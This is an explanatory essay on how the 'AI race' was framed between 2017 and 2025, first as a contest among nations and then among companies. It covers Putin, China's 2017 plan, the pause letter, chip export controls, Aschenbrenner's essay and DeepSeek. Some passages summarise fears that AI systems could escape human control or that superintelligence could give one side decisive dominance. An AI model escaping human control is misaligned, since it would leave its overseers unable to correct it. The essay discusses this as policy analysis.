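# How the Framing of the AI Race Shifted Between Nations and Companies, 2017–2025

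## What did "the AI race" mean between 2017 and 2019?

The "AI race" is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence and reap its benefits, but people who use the phrase have disagreed about who is competing. From 2017 to 2019, the best-known statements were about states, above all the United States and China. In 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT had turned AI into a mass product, they were about companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. By 2025, the focus had returned to the two countries. The framing affects policy, because people who see a race between companies tend to ask for rules that slow it down, while those who see a race between countries tend to ask for public money, trade restrictions and few limits on domestic companies.

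One event early in the period could be seen as part of a race between companies or between nations. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London sister company DeepMind, played the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go in Wuzhen and won every game. An observer could have seen this as a win for DeepMind over its rivals at Facebook or at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of their parent company Alphabet, was thinking about China. In a talk that November, transcribed in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said the more interesting thing was that all of China's top computer scientists had attended.

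A framing of the AI race presupposes who is racing, for what prize, and who ought to act. In the national framing, states compete for economic and military power, and governments are expected to win by funding research, attracting talent and perhaps keeping technology from the other side. In the company framing, AI developers compete for researchers and customers and, in the most ambitious version, to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The responsibility to act then falls to regulators, or to the companies if they can agree to hold back. The two framings can overlap, since a company may compete both for itself and on behalf of its country.

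### Race, arms race, cold war

A race need not be hostile, since two countries can race to cure a disease and both end up with the cure. In an arms race, each side builds up weapons because the other does, so the term "AI arms race" implies that AI is something rivals stockpile. "AI cold war" also implies opposed political systems and blocs of allies.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024), a review of the academic literature, distinguishes talk of a race or competition from talk of an arms race or cold war. Heeks and He argue that the more military terms securitise AI, meaning that they present the other state as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. They trace "AI cold war" to an October 2018 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer. Thompson and Bremmer pointed to an earlier essay on the dangers of AI, which Henry Kissinger, the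 former US secretary of state, had published in The Atlantic that year. They wrote that by midsummer, talk of a cold-war arms race over AI was all over the American media.

The phrase "arms race" was older, and its first prominent users wanted to prevent one. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) begins with a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers warned that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. By 2018 people who wanted more military AI were also using the phrase, though they did not always claim that the race had begun. While arguing for more investment, Michael Griffin, then US under secretary of defense, said that there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it".

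### Putin's open lesson

The most quoted sentence of the period came from Russia. On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin held a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl for students choosing their careers. The organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. Putin's opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), were mostly a pep talk. He told the students that some countries had far more people than Russia and some had better technology, so their generation would have to outdo the country's competitors. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies.

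At the same event, Putin said that AI was the future of all humankind and brought dangers as well as opportunities. He told the students that "whoever becomes the leader" in AI would be "the ruler of the world". He added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, in the Associated Press (2017) translation, and promised that Russia would share its know-how. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reports that Putin compared this to the way Russia shares its nuclear technology.

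Several news reports carried both halves of Putin's statement, but some changed its subject from "whoever" to a country. A CNN report carried by GantNews used "the country that takes the lead", and Engadget made the same change in its headline, *Putin says the country that perfects AI will be 'ruler'* (2017). Wired went further, with a headline about AI fuelling a "new global arms race" among superpowers, which is preserved in a CSUN university blog post, *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017).

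"The country" is a reasonable guess at what Putin meant by "whoever", since he had been talking about national competitors and went on to imagine Russia in the lead. But Meyer interpreted the warning about monopoly differently, linking it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Elon Musk. They feared that AI might advance from its present level to superintelligence so fast that the first research effort to get there would leave all the others behind. On that reading, "whoever" could just as well be a laboratory.

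Musk saw the AI race as a competition between nations and was alarmed by it. "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3," he replied, as quoted in Political Wire's *Putin Says Whoever Leads AI Will Rule World* (2017). The national framing was therefore not limited to people who wanted to win the race.

François Hollande, then president of France, had made a similar claim before Putin. Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics*, an article by the Russia specialist Julien Nocetti, recalls that Hollande said in March 2017 that the nations that master AI "will be the powers of tomorrow". Nocetti treats the two statements as the same idea, which is nearly right, but Hollande's leaves room for several powers while Putin's has one ruler. That ruler would hold what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder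 could dominate all rivals, and this prospect makes coming second look much worse.

### The 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ("the 2017 plan"). DigiChina's English translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), describes a race between countries. The State Council wrote that AI had become "a new focus of international competition", that the major developed countries were already treating it as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China had to seize the initiative. It was using other countries' plans to justify its own, and within months Americans would cite China's plan to justify a national plan for the United States.

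China aimed to draw level with the advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted its core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, with related industries worth about ten times as much in 2030.

Other passages in the plan fit the idea of a race less well. The State Council claimed a world lead in voice and image recognition and second place in papers and patents, but it also conceded that China trailed the developed countries. It said China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was short of high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. One of the plan's four basic principles was "Market-Dominant". Companies were to choose their own technical routes and take the main role in setting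 commercial standards, while government supplied planning, policy support, regulation and security. Another principle combined open-source sharing with civil-military integration, the two-way transfer of results between civilian and military research, and a foreign reader could quote either half alone.

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 August, collected differing readings of the plan by the analysts who had translated it. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compared the plan to a Santa's list and thought some items were included only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. He called it "not a moonshot" because it lacked a single clear objective, but he still expected real money to follow. He considered it an error to see the plan as merely a ploy for world domination, because military modernisation was one goal among many and the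 Chinese leadership was mainly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population, city traffic and unaccountable officials.

Elsa Kania, writing in the same brief, saw China as seeking to lead in AI. She argued that its leaders regarded AI innovation as a core part of international competition and had backed their ambition with a detailed agenda and significant funding. She thought China might even surpass the United States. She drew attention to the planned military uses, including support for command decisions and defence equipment, but warned that moving breakthroughs from civilian to military settings would not be straightforward.

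These readings are compatible, because Creemers was explaining why the Chinese government wanted AI and Kania was explaining how far it meant to go. A government can want world-leading AI mainly for hospitals and factories, and its military will still use some of it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, who wrote the middle part of the brief, challenged the national framing more sharply. They saw the plan as the work of a science ministry that was losing influence and hoped AI would keep it relevant. They argued that government planners were unlikely to lead China's AI development in substance, because private companies held the data and could pay for the talent. They also doubted that "one nation leading in AI" meant very much, since a system trained on Chinese speech might be the best in the world and still be hard to sell to speakers of other languages.

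### How Americans used it

Little of this nuance reached Washington. Schmidt, for example, chaired both Alphabet and a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. In his talk on 1 November 2017, he said that he had read the Chinese plan and that it was "pretty simple".

| By | Target in the 2017 plan | Schmidt's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with advanced levels worldwide | China will have caught up |
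| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | China will be better than the United States |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading; China the primary AI innovation centre | China will dominate the AI industries |

The first line of Schmidt's summary is fair to the Chinese plan. The second drops the word "some", and the third changes leading to dominating. Schmidt's own forecast was milder. He assumed that the American lead would last another five years and that the two countries might then be roughly level. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) nevertheless presented the Chinese timetable as his prediction. The Washington Examiner's *Google* report attributed the plan to dominate to "China's military". A month later Gregory Allen, a CNAS fellow who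 had helped to transcribe the talk, described it as a "wake-up call" in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*.

Schmidt wanted the United States to have a national strategy. He objected to the Trump administration's proposed cuts to basic research, which Defense One put at $4.3 billion, and to immigration rules that kept out Iranian computer scientists he wanted to hire. His model was the "Sputnik moment", when a Soviet satellite frightened the United States into founding NASA. He said he did not care whether the country acted out of fear or leadership. When a State Department official in the audience said that an arms race was coming, Schmidt answered that Chinese progress did not necessarily mean there would be one. He also doubted that export limits would work on a technology with no equivalent of fissile material. He fully embraced the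 national framing when asking for research money and visas, but resisted it when it pointed towards restrictions on his industry.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a similar argument on 10 April 2018. The Senate had called him in after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of some 87 million users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help and which would not. According to the transcript in CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg favoured clearer privacy notices and more control for users. He also said companies should obtain special consent for face recognition, but that American firms still had to be free to innovate or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors" who lived under different rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a later and critical history of the idea, treats the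 testimony as an early case of a technology company using China to fend off regulation. The description fits, though the exchange was mild and Zuckerberg endorsed one new rule in the same answer. The rivals he described were also companies, and China mattered because its rules were looser. Earlier in the hearing he had used the words "arms race" for Facebook's struggle against people in Russia who ran fake accounts.

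In a third, bolder case, Sam Altman, a co-founder of the AI lab OpenAI, reportedly warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One unnamed official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". This account is second-hand, from Transformer's summary of a New Yorker report. But Altman's claim fits poorly with the plan China published that summer. The original Manhattan Project had a single goal, the atomic bomb, and Creemers could not find a single goal in the 2017 plan. A secret programme could have existed alongside the public one, but the official was evidently not persuaded that it did.

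### The race between laboratories

All three men ran or had founded competing organisations, and the company framing appeared even in Schmidt's talk about China. Richard Harknett, a political scientist in the audience, suggested that strategists should treat Alphabet as an actor whose interests might differ from those of the United States. Schmidt replied that Alphabet operated under American law, then named Facebook, Baidu and his own company as the leaders in the field. He had said a little earlier that if anyone was going to invent general intelligence, it would be DeepMind, whose researchers were in London and worried about Brexit.

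Two weeks after that talk, researchers at the University of Cambridge finished a paper that described both races in one sentence. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the rhetoric of a race was spreading, sometimes in a military context and sometimes more broadly. They thought it reflected real changes, as industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and states such as China were announcing that they meant to lead the world in AI.

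Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were mainly interested in the harm that an AI race, or just talk of one, could do. A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and may lead states into conflict. Talk of a race is also risky, because people who believe they are in one may start to act accordingly. By that reasoning, a speech like Schmidt's would make a race slightly more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what AI researchers could do about these risks, and looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage cooperation. Their paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, shared the best-paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society in February 2018.

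Two months later, OpenAI raised the same worry in its Charter, a short public statement of principles. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a competitive race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. This passage refers to competing "projects" without identifying them by country. If the New Yorker's account is accurate, Altman had described the race differently to intelligence officials only the year before, naming China as the rival and proposing funding for OpenAI to speed up its work.

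## Why did the race come to mean a contest among companies in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free, on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft showed a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot built on technology from its partner OpenAI.

Bass (2023) reported for Bloomberg that Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google, the market leader in search, by being first to offer conversational answers. "A race starts today in terms of what you can expect," said Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023). The press took up the word, most prominently in the New York Times' *A Tech Race Begins as Microsoft Adds A.I. to Its Search Engine* (2023). The technology newsletter Platformer went further with *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*,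 although the companies were competing for the web search market.

This race was much easier to see than the one in China's 2017 plan, which set government targets for 2030, because two companies were now offering rival products that anyone could try. Baidu, the Chinese entrant, also presented its launch as a response to the market. When it released Ernie Bot in March, its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that the product was not perfect yet. He said he was launching it "because the market demands it", according to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. The launch disappointed investors, and Baidu lost $3 billion in market value.

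### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) turned the company framing into a political demand. The open letter, dated 22 March, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, who in 2017 had worried about competition between nations.

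The racers in the letter are "AI labs", the companies or company divisions that build the most capable general models. It describes them as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators can understand or reliably control, and it names no country. Under Nadella, Microsoft was racing for search users, while the letter is about systems that might one day outnumber and outsmart people.

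The institute asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Labs could continue other AI research. The institute wanted them to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, and to work with policymakers on new regulators, liability rules and the tracking of large computing facilities. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

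Part of the case came from OpenAI. Its Charter had already expressed concern about a race with no time for safety, and a later OpenAI statement said that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter quotes this statement and says that point has come.

This remedy makes sense if companies are the racers. Suppose three labs would all prefer to go more slowly, but each fears losing customers and researchers to the other two. None will slow down alone, but if all three stop together, each is less likely to lose its place. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) relies on this reasoning, suggesting that the labs' leaders probably wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure, which a joint commitment would relieve. There were very few labs, which makes agreement easier, and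 a government can compel any lab that refuses. States in a race have no such authority above them, so they would need something like a treaty and a way to check that the other side was complying.

The letter calls on "governments" to impose the moratorium but does not say which ones, or what should happen if the United States agrees and China does not.

### Would a pause help China?

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, raised this problem two weeks later. He told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause because "it will simply benefit China". In the same interview, which Prakash summarises, he said that people might be understating the technology's dangers and that companies could end up in a "race to the bottom", releasing systems without knowing what they were doing. Schmidt therefore described the company race much as the letter did, but rejected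 the pause because of the race between nations. He wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails because he expected the government's response to be clumsy.

Military officials made the same objection. "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas," said John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, told lawmakers that American forces had a "tenuous" advantage over China in AI, which would weaken if private developers halted their work, MeriTalk reported.

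Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also opposed a pause, but without mentioning China. He did not expect companies to stop and said he would rather see government move faster, according to *Microsoft president* (Capelouto, 2023).

The investor Marc Andreessen turned the China objection into a general case against restricting AI. In his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he dismissed most of the feared harms and called the prospect of China, rather than the West, achieving global dominance in AI the greatest risk. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party saw AI as a tool for controlling the population and meant to spread that model abroad through its networks, loans and apps. He proposed letting big companies and startups build as fast as they could, leaving open-source AI unregulated, and combining private and public effort to make Western AI dominant, "including ultimately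 inside China itself". He took his slogan, "We win, they lose", from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union.

Andreessen wanted the companies to keep racing each other. He thought their rivalry, which the pause letter treats as the danger, would make the West stronger and help it win. But in the same essay he argues that nobody can ban AI because it is "math and code", the easiest material in the world to come by, and will be everywhere. If that is right, it is less clear how any one country could dominate it.

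Andreessen also had money at stake, since AI was central to many of the startups he invested in, as Guzman noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023). The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, complained that Andreessen questioned the motives of people paid to worry about AI but never examined his own. His financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence for the argument about China, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Andreessen had also noticed how well the argument worked. Fortune (2023) reported that in July he told an interviewer that AI policy conversations in Washington went differently once someone brought up China.

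How much a pause would have helped China depended on how far behind China was. The Future of Life Institute had responded that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system they cannot control. But the letter asked for *at least* six months, and the institute conceded that the policy work would take longer, which weakens the first argument.

A fuller answer came in June from three researchers on Chinese AI, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China’s AI Prowess*, an article for Foreign Affairs. They were defending regulation in general, not the pause. One of their targets was a warning by Sam Altman, who had told the Senate in May that regulation might slow American industry so much that China made faster progress. (Altman was also recommending that the government license the most powerful systems.)

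Chinese AI researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding that their country's large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Some of the models that had alarmed Americans were less impressive than they first seemed. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples at the launch of Ernie Bot. Of the Chinese language models whose chips the three researchers could identify, 17 used chips from Nvidia, an American company, and only three used Chinese ones.

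Chinese developers also faced regulation. Under rules in force since January 2023, companies had to "dispel rumors" that their products generated, and draft rules from April would have required them to verify that their training data was true. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

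Toner, Xiao and Ding's most important claim for the pause debate was that Chinese labs relied on adapting research published abroad. They compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. If Chinese labs were two years behind and kept going at full speed, a six-month American pause would still leave them eighteen months behind. If they depended on American research, they would slow down too. Schmidt could fairly reply that a shorter lead already benefits China, even if China never overtakes. But he would then have to weigh that benefit against the dangers he himself had described, and he gave no estimate of the gap in the remarks Prakash reports.

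The two sides therefore assumed different things about who was near the frontier. The pause letter treated only a handful of labs as relevant for the next six months, while Schmidt, Sherman and Nakasone assumed that a foreign rival was close enough to benefit from even a short halt. Toner, Xiao and Ding had the best evidence in 2023, though it rested partly on private conversations and covered only language models. The gap they described could also close, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025. Jeffrey Ding later gave a second reason for doubting Chinese strength. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate that countries also differ in how well they spread new technology through their economies, and that by this measure China was "far from being a science and technology superpower".

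### Commitments and a summit

No government imposed a moratorium, but the first policies after ChatGPT addressed companies. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new systems before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. These promises resemble the safety protocols proposed in the pause letter, but the companies could keep them without pausing or slowing the race.

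In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that developers of the most capable systems had a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe. China attended in much the same role as the other governments, as a state worried about what developers might do. But it was not part of an agreement on the second day, in which a smaller group of governments and several leading companies backed government testing of new models before release.

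### The China race inside government

American policy on computer chips had followed the national framing since before ChatGPT. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, reported that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, the commission wanted more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Schmidt had been sceptical of export limits in 2017, but his commission now supported them for this equipment.

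Some people around the commission later made policy. Jason Matheny, for example, had worked there before joining the White House science office, and Transformer, citing Wired, counts him among a few officials who laid the groundwork for the export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the thinking publicly in September 2022, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He put AI in one of the three families of technology that he said would matter most in the coming decade, and listed protecting America's technological advantages among the pillars of policy.

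Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. The stated concern was military use, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). But the controls went far beyond the Chinese military. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains how four restrictions fitted together:

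- China could no longer buy the most powerful AI chips.
- Chinese firms could not use American software to design their own, or have foreign factories make them.
- Chinese factories could not buy the American equipment needed to make advanced chips.
- Chinese toolmakers could not buy American components to build that equipment themselves.

The first restriction applied to chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-exchange threshold singled out chips meant for the large clusters that train AI models and spared those in games consoles. Sellers could apply for a licence, but officials told them to expect a refusal.

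The controls covered civilian buyers because narrower ones had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. China's policy of civil-military integration made it still harder to separate military buyers from civilian ones. The new rule therefore applied to everyone operating in China, including the army, Baidu and American companies with data centres there. CSIS describes the aim as strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". The rule treated Baidu as part of a rival state's capacity rather than as one more competitor, as the company framing does.

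The controls remained in force throughout 2023, and in June the Biden administration was preparing to widen them, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023), which describes two superpowers competing for supremacy in AI. So even the press did not present the race only as a contest among companies that year. The company framing dominated the discussion of chatbots and their safety, while the discussion of chips was about China.

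Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) suggests that China mattered most to senior officials in both discussions. The column, written in the administration's last days, reports that every background conversation with Biden's high command "came back to China". It says the officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but privately calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead, and "nothing else matters, they basically said". That last remark paraphrases unnamed people and is too strong if taken literally, since the same administration had negotiated the safety commitments and signed a declaration alongside China. The export controls are better evidence, because the administration adopted them before ChatGPT existed and kept them afterwards.

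In the same column, Sullivan addressed both races. He told Axios that he wanted the United States to prevail over China, but also thought that Donald Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. He said AI differed from nuclear weapons and space because private companies were developing it outside government control. Washington would need "a new model of relationship" with them, he said, but he could not yet say whether that meant regulation, public support or something more ambitious.

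## How did the national framing return in 2024 and 2025?

In 2023, people who feared superintelligence talked mostly about companies, while concern about China centered on chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these fears in June 2024 in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Like the pause letter's signatories, Aschenbrenner (2024) thought AI might soon escape human control, but he concluded that the United States had to build superintelligence first.

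### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with a forecast that AI models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He based it on the growth of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Both had been growing by roughly half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, a year. If that continued, he thought, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 could happen again by then.

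AI would then improve itself. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* suggests that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, into a year or less. This would lead to systems vastly smarter than people.

The strongest objection to this step is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. A hundred million automated researchers would still have to share the same machines for their experiments. Aschenbrenner accepted that this was an important bottleneck, but replied that they could get far more out of each chip by testing ideas on small models, making fewer mistakes and choosing their experiments better. Nobody could check that estimate in 2024. If it was too optimistic and the intelligence explosion took ten years instead of one, a lead of a few months would matter little.

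Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a fast intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a decisive strategic advantage. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because the leading country could find and disable those weapons.

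China was not close to such a lead, and Aschenbrenner rated its models as equal at best to those of second-tier American labs. But he thought it could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The American labs guarded their secrets so badly that he expected the key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months.

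*IV. The Project* therefore argued that the race had to become a government matter. Aschenbrenner likened letting a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge into a national effort, perhaps as defence contractors like Boeing, that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that only the state could keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of the most powerful weapon ever built. He presented this mainly as a prediction, but he also called it the only sane option.

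Aschenbrenner recognized that the labs were racing each other, and he used their race as a model for the one between the United States and China. He compared China in 2024 to Google in late 2022, when OpenAI looked far ahead and Google had not yet tried hard. But if the goal is military dominance, it matters much less which American company gets there first. Their rivalry becomes a national weakness, because no lab can easily slow down for safety on its own.

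Aschenbrenner agreed with the Future of Life Institute that developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment. The institute wanted them to do so by agreement, whereas he wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to pause without losing its lead. With a lead of two years, it could spend some of that time on safety, but with only two months, it would keep racing. He thought a treaty was unrealistic because any government that expected a few months' lead to bring dominance would be strongly tempted to cheat. He proposed offering China a deal only once it had clearly lost. China would accept limits on its own AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

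By Aschenbrenner's own account, the Chinese government had not yet recognised the importance of AGI, so an American crash programme might itself prompt China to race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling in this way. Aschenbrenner argued that China would notice anyway once AI companies were worth trillions and software was replacing engineers. That is a reasonable case that China would eventually join the race, but it doesn't address whether an American programme would make China join sooner, which matters because in his argument a few months could decide the outcome.

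### Altman, Amodei and a new Manhattan Project

The essay soon reached people outside the AI industry. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised it in a numbered list that month, including the claim that superintelligence would be America's most important defence project.

On 25 July 2024 the Washington Post published Sam Altman's article "Who will control the future of AI?". He described one future in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI, and another in which authoritarian governments use it to strengthen their hold on power. He said there was no third option. As evidence he cited China's target for 2030 and Putin's remark to the schoolchildren, using the version that says "the country" instead of "whoever". Altman wanted better security at the labs, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and investment,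 and international norms for safety. A year earlier he had recommended to the Senate that the most powerful systems be licensed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's potential benefits in fields such as medicine. In it he proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND, according to Transformer. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its rivals. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to a growing group of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Aschenbrenner's plan had included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei's offer required support for promoting democracy, which would make it harder for the Chinese Communist Party to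 accept.

In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. In 2017 Altman had reportedly warned of a Chinese Manhattan Project. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure an American programme, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream. The commission's version was less drastic than Aschenbrenner's, because it proposed long-term government contracts and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies without asking them to merge.

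### China and a Californian bill

Opponents of AI regulation also invoked competition with China. California's bill SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. Transformer calls it the first American proposal of its kind. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, co-founded by Marc Andreessen, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

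The safety tests in California's SB 1047 would have let China overtake American labs only if they slowed those labs by more than their lead. Anthropic, which would have had to comply, told the governor in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether people used them for anything risky, so the veto is poor evidence that the argument about China persuaded him.

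### What DeepSeek showed

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown in September 2024. DeepSeek also let anyone download and run the model. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

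R1 was good evidence that the gap had shrunk. Chinese researchers had put it at two or three years or more in 2023, and on this kind of task it was now a matter of months. R1 was much weaker evidence that frontier AI had become cheap. The widely reported figure of about $5.6 million was DeepSeek's estimate for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and it left out earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek also relied on American hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 export controls and which the United States banned from sale to China in 2023.

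Washington saw R1 as China's model rather than as one more competitor for OpenAI, even though DeepSeek was a private company that had grown out of a hedge fund. David Sacks, the investor whom Trump had put in charge of AI policy, said R1 proved that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung" American companies. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) notes that the main requirement Biden's order placed on developers was to share safety test results with the government. OpenAI had built and released o1 while the order was in force, so it is hard to see R1 as evidence that this requirement had held anyone back.

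Amodei drew a different lesson in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year. A Chinese company that spent less to roughly match American models seven to ten months old was therefore more or less on trend. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, developers usually spend the savings on a better model, so each chip becomes more valuable. He expected that systems smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, and that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar point in 2024, when he said his problem was the chip bans, not money.

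More chips would make DeepSeek a stronger competitor, even if the shortage had taught it to be efficient. Sacks's advice was about what the United States should stop doing to its own companies, and Amodei's was about what it should keep doing to China's, so a government could follow both.

### Trump's policy in 2025

The new administration acted on Sacks's lesson first. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned other governments against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes. China signed the summit's closing declaration but the United States and Britain did not, although all three had signed the one at Bletchley.

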